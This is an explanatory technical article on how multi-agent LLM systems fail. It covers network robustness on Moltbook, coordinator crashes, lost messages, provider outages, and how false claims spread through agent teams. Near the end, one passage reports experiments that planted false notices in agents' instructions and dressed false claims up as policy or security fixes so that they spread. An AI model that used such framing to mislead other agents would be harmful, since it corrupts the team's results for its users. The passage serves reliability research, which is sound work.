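The best-fitting power law for in-degree had an exponent of 1.53, well below the usual range of 2 to 3. If a network with such an exponent kept growing, even its mean degree would increase without limit. But the observed and predicted cumulative distributions differed by up to about 0.19, and Sodano and colleagues concluded that the network was not strictly scale-free. A pure power law with this exponent, starting at one link, would also have a median of 2, whereas the observed median was 6. The data show a heavy tail, but they don't justify using the scale-free formulas to predict when Moltbook would break up.

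The network also had a dense core of 343 agents, or 0.9% of the total, each linked to at least 102 others in the core. The researchers found it by repeatedly removing agents with too few links to those that remained, raising the minimum until any higher value would have removed everyone.

They then removed agents at random, in order of in-degree, or in order of out-degree. The table shows the size of the giant component after each removal as a share of its original size.

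| Order of removal | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Highest in-degree first | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Highest out-degree first | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Nearly all of the drop to 0.78 comes from the removed agents themselves. With 20% of the agents gone, the giant component can be at most about 0.80 of its original size. Dividing 0.78 by 0.80 shows that about 97% of the surviving agents were still connected. The same calculation gives about 61% after removal by in-degree and 19% after removal by out-degree.

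Moltbook is more vulnerable to targeted removal than a random graph with a similar number of links, in which almost all the remaining nodes would stay connected after the best-connected 20% were removed. But it is sturdier than the scale-free example with an exponent of 2.5, which broke up after losing about 2% of its nodes. Moltbook still had a connected group of about 6,000 agents after losing its 8,000 or so most wide-ranging commenters, so an attacker would have to disable a great many accounts to break it up completely.

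The most surprising result is the drop in the giant component to 0.75 after removing just the 1% of agents with the highest out-degree. Removing those 400 or so agents disconnected about 9,600 others, or roughly 24 each. Sodano and colleagues infer that agents which start many interactions hold the network together more than agents which attract attention. The drop could also have a more mundane cause, such as accounts that greet every newcomer. At least a quarter of users had never written a comment, so their only links came from comments on their own posts. A greeting account would be the only link to many of these users, and deleting it would isolate them on the graph even if none of them had ever read the greeting.

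### What a comment graph can't show

The Moltbook graph shows who has commented on whom, but not whether any agent depended on those comments. If a prolific commenter disappears, the agents that received its comments may lose nothing they were using, whereas the research assistant's workers lose instructions they need when their coordinator fails. A better test would pause a busy agent and count the tasks that others then failed to finish.

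The graph is also static, so a single comment creates a permanent link even if the two agents never interact again. In the removal tests, Sodano and colleagues also ignored the direction of the links, which placed 99.9% of the agents in one component. When direction was included, the largest group in which every agent could reach every other contained only 33.5% of the agents. The removal table therefore describes a network with far more two-way routes than the comments provide.

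The surviving agents could also make new links. Any agent that can still read the forum can comment on a stranger's post, so two groups that look separate on the graph could be in contact a minute later. The test doesn't account for these new links, just as the removal tests that Doyle and colleagues criticised didn't account for rerouting.

The agents can't easily replace Moltbook itself. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains that they interact through the site's programming interface. The site is therefore a hub, though it does not appear in the comment graph. If it went down, no agent could reach any other on the forum, no matter how the comments had been distributed.

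Other studies of Moltbook also found concentrated attention. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Outgoing activity varied especially widely between agents, and a small group started an exceptionally large number of interactions. This is consistent with the strong effect of removing agents by out-degree. The giant component was close to the size predicted from the agents' degrees alone.

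The same study found that well-connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones, much as each hub at the edge of Doyle and colleagues' designed network serves many small users. But the dense core of 343 agents suggests that many of Moltbook's hubs are also linked to one another, so losing a single hub would probably do little to separate the others. The agents most at risk of being cut off are those with only one or two links.

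Measurements depend heavily on how researchers build the graph. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found an average degree of only 4.2, far below the mean in-degree of 14.4 in Sodano and colleagues' data, with an average path of 3.44 links and a longest shortest path of 9. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) counts both comments on posts and replies to comments as links. *Let There Be Claws* uses a graph of comments and a second network that links agents who take part in the same discussions. If ten agents comment on one post and never answer one another, the comment graph is a star around the post's author, but a network that links everyone in the discussion is a mesh. Removing the author breaks up the star but leaves the mesh connected. Sodano and colleagues also cite David Holtz's *The anatomy of the Moltbook social graph* (2026) as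 an early description of the network, and judge that the first studies point to very uneven activity and a few central agents.

There is little evidence on whether humans controlled the accounts. Sodano and colleagues describe a network that formed without direct human participation, whereas *Let There Be Claws* says only that the agents "may operate autonomously". A comment graph records which account wrote a comment, but not whether a person told the agent to write it. A hub might owe its position to an owner who set it to comment every few seconds. One owner might also run several hubs, which could then all stop at once. Neither possibility changes the removal table, but both weaken the claim that agents left to themselves form fragile networks.

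### Why small teams need a different model

A team of 3 to 20 agents is too small to show a power law, so the argument over power laws is irrelevant to it. Even one of Broido and Clauset's looser categories requires at least 50 nodes in the part of the distribution that follows the power law. Voitalov and colleagues define a power law by what happens as degrees grow without limit, but no agent in a team of 20 can have more than 19 partners.

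A team with one coordinator and no links between workers is best modeled as a star. Suppose such a team has 20 agents and loses four at random, the same 20% as in the Moltbook test. The coordinator has an 80% chance of surviving, in which case all 16 remaining agents stay connected. Otherwise, 16 isolated workers remain. The largest connected group is therefore either 0.80 or 0.05 of the original team. The average over many trials would be 0.65, which no single trial could produce.

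The average effect of random losses is a good guide to what will happen in a large network, where those losses affect many agents of every kind. It is nearly useless in a star, because almost everything depends on whether one known agent keeps working. The builder can estimate how often that agent fails and test what the workers do without it, so there is no need to fit a curve to the team's links.

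## When the coordinator stops or its messages are lost

When a coordinator crashes, the team's losses depend on how far the job has got. Suppose the research assistant's coordinator runs on a rented server that fails. The five workers, their language model and their search tools still work.

### From the first task to the last report

If the coordinator crashes a minute into the job, it may have assigned only the first two parts, retail prices and lithium. The other three workers stay idle. Workers see only their own parts of the question, so none of them can work out that imports, subsidies and installation costs are missing.

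If the coordinator crashes ten minutes in, the finished lithium report survives only if the worker keeps a copy or the messaging software stores undelivered messages. Otherwise, the report is lost when the worker shuts down, along with everything the worker read but left out of it.

The coordinator's own records are harder to replace. According to *PANDA*, the coordinator of a star has to keep track of the plan, the finished subtasks, their results and the subtasks still in progress. The research assistant's coordinator also has a history of decisions. If it rejected a set of retail prices because they left out sales tax, a new coordinator without that history may accept the same prices.

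The simplest response is to start again, but *PANDA* points out that this discards all the completed work. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for research on spatial data, gives the example of a task that takes five rounds of refinement. If it crashes in the third round with no saved progress, the coordinator can't tell which step finished last, and the task has to restart from the first round.

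A restart can also produce duplicate work. The old workers may still be running when the new coordinator sends out its own five tasks, so the user pays for both sets. Language models often divide the same question differently on a second attempt, so a report saved from the first attempt may not fit the new plan.

Repeating a web search wastes a little money, but repeating an action in the outside world can do real harm. Suppose the coordinator pays €400 for a market report and crashes before it records the purchase. Its replacement finds no record and buys the report again. Or suppose the coordinator crashes after emailing six of ten installers for quotes. A replacement that starts over will email those six again, and one that assumes the job was finished will never email the other four.

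*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing this case by stopping the program after an external action succeeds but before the system records it. When it recovers, the program should return the earlier result, bring the outside world to the intended state without doing the action twice, or stop and report that it doesn't know what happened.

### Why extra workers can't make a star more available

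Availability is the share of time during which a system can do its job. In a pure star, nothing gets done without the coordinator, so the system can't be available more of the time than the coordinator is. If the coordinator is available 99% of the time, the system is available at most 99% of the time.

Suppose any single worker could do the whole job, each worker is available 90% of the time, and failures are independent. With n workers, the chance that at least one is available is 1 − 0.1ⁿ, so the availability of the system is

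A = 0.99 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

This gives 89.1% with one worker, 98.0% with two, 98.9% with three and 98.999% with five. Adding more workers brings the system closer to 99% but cannot take it past that.

The research assistant does worse because it needs all five workers. If the coordinator and the workers are each available 99% of the time, all six are available at once only 0.99⁶ of the time, or about 94.1%. Each additional required worker lowers the figure.

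These two calculations assume independent failures, but the 99% ceiling doesn't. It follows from the team never working while the coordinator is down. A builder can raise it only with a more reliable coordinator or some way of working without that one agent, such as a standby.

Availability can also overstate how reliable a coordinator is. A coordinator that goes down for 36 seconds every hour is available 99% of the time, but if it saves no progress, it will never finish a job that takes an hour.

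### Experiments that stop agents

Several groups have deliberately stopped agents to test the effect, but few have singled out the coordinator. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, terminated agents at random in several existing systems. On a set of tasks that involved building programs with graphical interfaces, the success rate of MetaGPT, a team with predefined roles, fell from 70.5% to 7.4%. EvoMAC, another multi-agent system, fell from 72.8% to 48.0%, and a single agent working alone fell from 66.0% to zero. The paper's own system, which replaces agents that stop responding, fell from 75.3% to 71.1%.

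Any agent could stop in these runs, so the results don't isolate the effect of losing a hub. The crash tests in *PANDA* have the same limitation. Each system had ten workers and a set of questions that required facts from two Wikipedia pages, and at least one agent was made to crash during every question. Three existing systems, Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents, completed none of the questions. PANDA completed all of them, whether its agents formed a star, a chain or a mesh.

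A central coordinator can't fully explain those zeros, because AgentNet is a chain and did just as badly as Magentic-One, which is a star. None of the three systems could recover from a crash. Magentic-One failed after about 8 or 9 seconds, whereas Internet of Agents took 100 seconds or more because it detected a crash only when a subtask timed out.

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran teams with different combinations of agents missing, sometimes including the coordinator, to calculate how much each agent contributed to success. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, they scored how evenly the contributions were spread, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Teams without a coordinator scored 0.72 if the agents worked separately and 0.71 if they all shared their findings. Teams with a coordinator scored 0.58, because success depended more heavily on a few indispensable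 agents such as the coordinator.

Teams with both a coordinator and direct links between all the workers scored 0.60, almost the same as a pure star, as one would expect if such links can't replace the coordinator's plan. But Lu and colleagues caution that removing a coordinator can leave a system unable to run. Researchers who count that as a score of zero confuse what the agent adds to the answer with its role in keeping the software running.

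The same researchers tested a cheaper method, asking a language model to predict how a team would do without a particular agent. On PlanCraft, the model's predictions were wrong for 30% to 52% of individual tasks, mostly because it predicted success where the real team failed. Builders who want to know how their system performs without its coordinator therefore need to run it with the coordinator switched off.

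Removing an agent before a run starts doesn't show what happens when one crashes partway through, when there is work to lose. A test of *SWARM+* (2026), a system for distributing computing jobs, comes closer. Its developers killed a coordinator 60 seconds into a run, and 491 of 500 jobs finished before the experiment ended. But a second coordinator was already in place to take over, so the test doesn't show what happens without a backup.

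None of these experiments crashes a language-model coordinator at a known point in a job, with no backup, and compares the damage with that from losing a worker. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) provides tools for such a test. Its software can delay the messages or model calls of one chosen agent, such as the planner in a coding team, and record what follows.

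### When the agents keep running but a message is lost

Researchers know much more about what happens when every agent keeps running but a message between them is lost or damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks, including shopping, administration and Reddit-style discussion on test websites, as well as fixing software and office work.

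The paper compares three small teams. In Sequential, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes its finding to an agent that makes the final decision. Flat adds a link to this chain that carries a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. In Hierarchical, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives the evidence and decides. Despite their names, Flat is a chain with a shortcut rather than a mesh, and Hierarchical is a coordinator with a single worker.

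The researchers interfered with messages at three points: the request that tells an agent what to do, the observation returned by a website or tool, and the handoff of finished evidence to whichever agent checks it or makes the decision. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived too late, out of date, incomplete or altered.

Across all the faults, Flat succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. Almost all of this gap came from faults in the evidence handoff. When the evidence failed to arrive, Flat's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other two. When the evidence arrived with altered content, Flat's advantage was about 42 points. When the fault affected a request or an observation, the three teams' success rates differed by at most 0.7 points.

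Flat's shortcut carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent, which still has its own copy if the verifier's is lost. But if the original request never reaches the worker, there is no evidence to send by either route. An extra link therefore helps only if it carries the missing information and bypasses the place where the fault occurred.

The overall figure of 53.0% also depends on which faults the researchers chose. In the main set of runs, five of the six kinds of fault occurred at the evidence handoff, where the shortcut can help, and one occurred at the request. A system that loses requests more often than evidence would gain much less from the shortcut.

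The results for administrative web tasks show how much timing matters. The table gives the team's success rates when messages never arrived. It covers one of the three language models and includes only tasks that the team had completed when there was no fault.

| Team | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
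| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker consults a website repeatedly, so it often gets another chance to find information it missed. In Sequential and Hierarchical, 110 runs lost an observation. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. Once the worker had stopped searching and handed over its evidence, losing a single message made the run fail. In the discussion, software and office tasks, the agents never went back for missing information, and every run that lost a request or an observation failed.

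Adding a second route helped more than using a better language model. Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek V4 Flash with two versions of Qwen on 1,408 matched cases. Changing the model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while changing to Flat fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes mostly fixed different runs.

The Hierarchical team is the most similar of the three to the research assistant, but its 3.2% isn't a reliable forecast for a larger star. It has only one worker, so if that worker's evidence is lost, the team has no other evidence to use. If the research assistant loses the report on imports, its coordinator still has four others and can ask for the fifth again.

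The experiment also doesn't measure a coordinator crash. The researchers left out the first message, which sends the task to the team, because losing it can prevent any work from starting. In every run they counted, the agents on both sides of the fault were still running. A crashed coordinator can't send its next request or receive any reports, so messages would be lost at all three points at once.

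### Silent failures and what can repair them

A missing message usually causes a visible problem, such as a step that never finishes, but a damaged message may not. Of the 8,335 failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The share of silent failures was 76.2% when part of the content was missing and zero when evidence never arrived at the handoff.

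In one Reddit-style task, the worker's message was readable but lacked three required pieces of evidence when it reached the verifier, which accepted it. The team's final answer was correct, but the test counted the run as a failure because the remaining evidence didn't support that answer. Some of the reported failures are therefore failures to justify an answer, which matter more in an audit than in a casual search.

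Flat had far fewer failures than Sequential overall, but almost as many silent ones (16.6% of runs, compared with 17.6%). Because the shortcut had removed most of the visible failures, about half of Flat's remaining failures were silent. Adding a second route may therefore make a system fail less often but make its failures harder to spot.

A further 1,098 runs tested two kinds of protection. The first resends messages that don't arrive and ignores duplicates. It raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, but helped little when evidence was damaged. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. It raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100% when part of the evidence was missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence's identifying details were wrong.

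Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending alone rescued 67.9% and checking alone rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. In a separate test on Reddit-style tasks, checking raised success to only 77.8%, but this matched the team's success rate without faults.

Both methods depend on a good copy of the information still being available. In one series of 18 runs, combined protection rescued every Sequential run when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none when the fault also affected the replacement message. Flat survived the second case because of its shortcut, but failed every time when the fault reached both routes. Resending corrupted evidence repeats the error, so the worker has to go back to the original source.

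Fetching the evidence again needn't add much work if the system does it only when a check fails. In runs without faults, this approach made two fewer web requests per task than fetching it again every time, a reduction of about 13% to 15%.

Resending works only if the sender is still running and has kept the message. It can recover messages lost when the connection between the research assistant's coordinator and a worker breaks, but if the coordinator crashes, another agent has to take over using saved state.

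### One provider behind every agent

Most agents can't take a step without calling a language model on some company's servers. Like the Moltbook site, that company is a hub that doesn't appear in a diagram of which agents write to which. If all six agents in the research assistant use the same provider, turning the star into a mesh removes their dependence on the coordinator but not on the provider. The availability ceiling applies here too, so a team that can't work without its provider can't be available more of the time than the provider is.

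On June 2, 2026, this happened to users of Claude. Anthropic was investigating by 06:04 UTC, according to its *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026). The problem affected the chatbot, the developer console, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), which reproduces the status updates, shows that a fix was in place at 10:42 and Anthropic declared the incident over at 11:49, nearly five and three-quarter hours after it began.

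Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reported that business systems using the API received error codes instead of answers, and described reliance on one vendor as a single point of failure. ETV Bharat's *Claude AI Outage* (2026) reported trouble for developers whose applications depended on Claude. An agent team built on Claude could therefore have lost its coordinator and all its workers at once, even if its design had no faults.

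The outage may have been partial. Anthropic's updates mention elevated errors but don't give the share of requests that failed, and ETV Bharat quotes a user who was still getting replies. These accounts also don't give the number of agent tasks that failed. If every request had failed for the whole period, this incident alone would have limited a team that relied on the API to about 99.2% availability for June.

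Switching to another model from the same company may help in some outages but not in others. NDTV Profit's *Claude Down* (2026) lists separate problems on June 1 with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so a team using one of them might have avoided the problem by switching to another. But on June 16, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an error rate of around 10% across all Sonnet and Opus models for 37 minutes.

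Even a 10% error rate matters when agents make many calls. If a job needs 30 calls and each fails independently 10% of the time, the chance that all 30 succeed on the first attempt is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With one retry allowed per call, the chance that all 30 eventually succeed is 74%, and with two retries it is 97%. Real failures tend to come in bursts, so immediate retries will often help less than this. Retries also add load to a service that may already be overloaded.

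*ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports 634 failed subagent tasks in a run where a team of research agents worked on 1,266 difficult web-search questions. About 91% of these failures came from the model provider or the network, and only 5% came from the agents. More than half of the failures produced the same message, about a Microsoft Azure gateway that couldn't authenticate with the services behind it. Many subagent failures that looked separate therefore had the same source.

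The team answered 76.0% of questions correctly when no subagent had a failed task, but only 47.7% when five or more did. The failures may not explain all of that drop, because harder questions probably need more subagents for longer, which gives more of them a chance to fail. But the system could still return an answer after losing several workers, which a star can't do after losing its coordinator.

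An outage can also erase part of a team's history. After errors on September 29, 2026, Anthropic warned in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) that some messages sent over about an hour might not have been saved. Existing conversations mostly recovered before users could reliably start new coding sessions. Even after service returned, an agent team's coordinator might not have been able to resume where it had stopped.

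A model provider's outage also affects agents that have different owners and no links to one another. *Claude Outage Analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2026) reports that Claude's API returned errors and timeouts to users around the world on June 23. Using a second provider reduces the risk, but Thoughtworks warns that it makes a system more complex and that another model may give different results, so builders have to keep testing with both. It suggests using a different company that hosts the same model. This avoids the change in behaviour but doesn't protect against a fault in the model itself.

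## When the coordinator makes a mistake

A coordinator can do harm without going offline. Suppose the research assistant's coordinator tells all five workers that a tax cut on home batteries began in 2021, when it began in 2023. The worker studying retail prices looks for a drop in 2021 and reports a small one. The worker studying subsidies leaves out a scheme because its dates don't seem to fit. When the reports come back, the coordinator has two pieces of evidence for the wrong date, both produced by its own mistake.

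### How a false statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. They follow one false claim through a team and count an agent as infected if its output states the claim or depends on it. By this definition, the worker that left out the subsidy scheme counts as infected even if its report never mentions 2021.

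The model has two main parameters. The adoption probability, β, is the chance that an agent takes up the claim after reading one infected agent's message. The correction rate, δ, is the chance that an infected agent drops the claim in a given round, whether because it checks a source, corrects itself or simply forgets. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i is infected in round t, then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))]

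where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent was already infected and stays so, and the second is the chance of a new infection.

Repeated exposure makes an agent much more likely to adopt the claim. If β is 0.3, the chance is 30% after one infected message and 66% (1 − 0.7³) after three. The model treats the three messages as independent, even if all three senders copied the claim from the same coordinator.

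According to the equation, while few agents are infected, the infection settles into a pattern that changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ each round, so it grows when βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the communication graph, measures how strongly the pattern of links feeds an error back into the team.

For a star with n workers, ρ can be found by hand. If the coordinator has weight h and each worker has weight w, replacing every agent's weight with the sum of its neighbours' weights gives the coordinator nw and each worker h. If this step multiplies all the weights by the same number ρ, then nw = ρh and h = ρw, so ρ = √n and h = √n × w. The weights also measure how much early growth an error causes when it starts at each agent, so an error at the coordinator causes √n times as much early growth as the same error at a worker. That is about 2.2 times as much in the research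 assistant and 7.1 times as much in a star with 50 workers.

In a mesh of six agents, each agent has five neighbours, so all the weights are equal and ρ is 5. No agent is more dangerous than another, but the team is more exposed to errors than a star of the same size. If β is 0.1, an error in the research assistant's star dies out once agents correct more than 22% of false beliefs per round, compared with more than 50% in the mesh.

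### A mesh spreads errors too

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from experiments with five agents, running each topology 20 times for five rounds. The table also gives ρ for each topology.

| Topology | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |

The mesh has no hub but still ended almost fully infected, so removing the hub does not by itself stop an error from spreading. An agent in the mesh was less likely to adopt the claim from any one message, but it read messages from four other agents instead of one. These effects nearly cancel, so βρ is about the same as in the star.

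The growth rule fails for the chain because it tests for feedback, which an error doesn't need to reach a whole team. Messages in a chain travel in only one direction, so an error can never return to an agent that has already passed it on. This makes ρ zero, and the rule therefore predicts no growth. Yet the error reached 92% of the agents, because it only had to pass down the line once and agents almost never dropped it.

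The correction rates in the table are probably lower than they would be for real mistakes. The "false statement" in these runs was a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly. No agent had reason to object to it, whereas a worker might notice that a tax date contradicts its sources. With δ at or near zero, almost any β is enough for growth in a star or mesh, so these runs hardly test the threshold. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a rough guide for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

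The fitting method also gave every agent the same initial probability of infection, so the close match between model and data doesn't show that an error at the hub is worse than one at a worker. Testing that difference requires a separate experiment.

### Errors placed at the hub or at a worker

Xie and colleagues ran this experiment in two frameworks for building agent teams, CrewAI and LangGraph, each set up as a star with a coordinator and three workers. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the standing instructions of either the coordinator or one worker, then measured how far the notice spread.

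| Framework | Error placed at the hub | Error placed at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The gap is much larger than the model predicts. With three workers, the hub's weight is only √3 (about 1.7) times a worker's. If agents almost never drop a claim, the model predicts that the claim will eventually spread to every agent, wherever it starts.

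One likely reason is that the model uses the same β for every link. A worker must act on what the coordinator tells it, but a coordinator can treat a worker's report as one opinion among several. If β is 0.9 for messages from the coordinator and 0.1 for messages to it, the coordinator's early advantage in a star with five workers rises from 2.2 to √(5 × 0.9/0.1), or about 6.7. The figures for workers are therefore low partly because a working coordinator protects the team.

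Chance may also have protected the team. One infected agent out of four is already 25%, so rates of 10% to 16% suggest that even the worker with the false notice often failed to repeat it, unless the measure excludes that worker. LangGraph's coordinator runs only the worker it selects for each step, so a worker that is never selected can't spread the notice.

The 100% figure is best read as a worst case, because standing instructions carry more authority than ordinary text. The test resembles a coordinator with a wrong setting more than one that misreads a web page. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in at most 11.7% of runs in the two star frameworks. When they reworded it to sound like company policy or an urgent security fix, the figure rose to 98–100% in LangGraph but only 32–52% in CrewAI. Two teams with the same topology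 can therefore differ greatly in how often an error reaches the final result. A coordinator's mistakes may resemble the reworded claims more than the bare one, since they usually arrive as confident instructions.

Adding a reviewer did not reliably stop errors from spreading. Across six frameworks, including chains and meshes, an error in the first or central agent's instructions spread to every agent in five frameworks and to an average of 89% of agents in the sixth, even though the teams included agents assigned to check the work.

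The later an error is corrected, the more work there is to undo. In one of the chain frameworks, correcting the error at step 2 left an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. Some increase is inevitable, because errors have more time to build up. Even so, if the research assistant's coordinator discovers the right tax date after ten minutes, it has to find every search, comparison and omission that depended on the wrong one.

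### Mistakes that look normal

An agent can often work around a fault it can see. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Claude model on arithmetic in which each stage used the previous result, with one fault inserted into each run. When a calculation tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer 30% of the time. It never recovered when the fault was a corrupted earlier value, two conflicting results or a step taken too soon.

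Retrying didn't help with those last three faults because the wrong information was still there on the second attempt. Three Claude models of different strengths showed nearly the same pattern. It also held when the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application passing through four departments, though recovery from tool faults fell to 70% and recovery from ambiguous instructions rose to 40%.

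A trustworthy figure for comparison did help. In a further test, the model recovered from 67% of the faults that didn't involve tools when the prompt included the correct earlier value and permission to fix errors. Without that value, it recovered from only 8%. A worker in the research assistant usually lacks such a value too. It has only the coordinator's date for the tax cut, unless its own research turns up an independent one.

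A fault of this kind spoiled an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. Chen, Gu and colleagues point out that this growth is partly built into the test, since each stage has to use the previous result. A single model also played every part, so the experiment shows how a language model handles bad input, but not how separate agents question one another. In a real hierarchy, a team leader with its own sources might catch a mistake from the top.

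The same researchers tested how coordinators choose where to send a task. A coordinator that relied on keywords and labels failed all ten cases in which the labels were missing or misleading. A Claude model that read the task description got all ten right, but so did a simple program that compared the words of the description with examples. Some routing mistakes can therefore be fixed by changing what information the coordinator uses, without a more powerful model.

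### How often the coordinator is to blame

Injection tests show what happens after a coordinator makes an error, but not how often coordinators make them. To estimate how often, researchers examine failed runs and decide which agent was responsible. Two such studies from 2026 had very different results.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributed an average of 67.7% of failures in four systems to the coordinator. The share was highest, at 79%, in a system that searched documents and a knowledge graph. Its coordinator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. The share was lowest in a web-browsing system, but even there workers caused only 36.2% of failures, mostly because of broken image addresses and unexpected page content.

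In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three systems. They attributed 18% to 29% of failures to coordinators and planners, depending on the system. About half came from agents that act on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code.

Differences between the systems explain part of the gap. One of TraceElephant's three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that edits software, and the researchers treated its planning and editing functions as separate agents. Another, Captain-Agent, assembles a new team for each task. All four systems in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* had a fixed coordinator. But both studies included a version of Magentic-One and used some of the same test questions, so the choice of systems probably doesn't explain all of it.

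The choice of model may matter too. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the coordinator in all four systems, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers. A coordinator has to plan over many steps, which was a weakness of models from that period, so a stronger model might have lowered the share of failures attributed to the coordinator. TraceElephant ran the official version of each system.

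The labels differ more clearly. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* sorted every failure into one of two categories: planning and routing errors by the coordinator, or tool errors by a worker. If a worker uses its tools correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, the failure fits neither category, and labelling it a planning error would inflate the coordinator's share. TraceElephant instead attributes a failure to whichever agent acted at the first step after which the run could no longer succeed. If a worker invents a fact that the coordinator is supposed to check, the coordinator gets the blame because it missed the last chance to recover.

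This rule should often increase the coordinator's share, which makes TraceElephant's low figure harder to dismiss. However, the fatal step in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent usually came early, which Chen, Wang and colleagues link to the initial planning and routing, so planning may matter more than one would infer from a share of 18% to 29%.

Even experts with the full record of a run don't always agree on which agent was responsible for a failure. TraceElephant's three annotators scored 0.72 for agreement before they discussed their answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label, because the label depends on what the observer thinks a correct run would have looked like. If the worker on imports reports figures for the wrong year and the coordinator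 includes them, one observer may blame the worker's search and another the coordinator's failure to check the date.

Workers' failures also make the coordinator's job harder. When a worker returns an error or an irrelevant page, the coordinator has to notice, work out what is missing and change the plan. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* found that coordinators could handle some of these failures, but often lost track of the task while doing so, then repeated steps or stopped too soon. An annotator who sees a coordinator repeating steps will probably blame the coordinator, even if the problem began with a broken web page.

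Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers measured how undecided a coordinator was about which worker to call next, and fitted a curve to how this changed during a run. When they replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence, the parameter for the size of the early swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they inserted misleading signals, it rose to 9.85. The direction of these changes makes sense, but the numbers should be treated with caution. The curve has six adjustable parameters and the main fits covered only six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence for the underlying theory.

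Neither 67.7% nor 18–29% is a reliable rate for coordinators in general, but they give a sense of scale. Magentic-One has a coordinator and four workers, so an even split would give the coordinator 20% of the blame. Coordinators fail about as often as any other agent by TraceElephant's count of 18–29%, and far more often by the other count of 67.7%. Builders therefore can't assume that a coordinator is safer than its workers, and the injection tests suggest that its mistakes reach further.

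Coordinators' mistakes may also be harder to trace. In Magentic-One, an automated method identified the step that caused the failure in only 8% of the runs where that step came in the first third, compared with 52% where it came in the last third. A bad plan can look reasonable until the work based on it fails, and by then the record contains dozens of later steps that look more suspicious.

### Overload by accumulated context

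Coordinators make mistakes partly because they have so much to read. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a coordinator that manages a task step by step usually has to reread the whole history at each step. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) notes that this history grows with the number of steps multiplied by the average length of their outputs. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the coordinator reads about 100,000 tokens at step 50, and about 2.5 million over all 50 steps.

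If the history no longer fits in the context window, the system has to shorten it, and the coordinator may lose the record of which prices included sales tax. *LLM-as-Code* argues that reasoning gets worse well before the window is full, because models attend less to early information as the text grows. A coordinator could therefore use the wrong tax information even when the right information is still in its history.

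When a coordinator keeps every worker's messages in one shared context, adding a worker can make its guidance worse for all the others. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) tested coordinators that worked this way and gave each worker guidance when that worker had a decision to make. These coordinators were right 60% of the time with three workers but only 21% with ten. Accuracy fell further when the workers had more varied tasks or longer histories.

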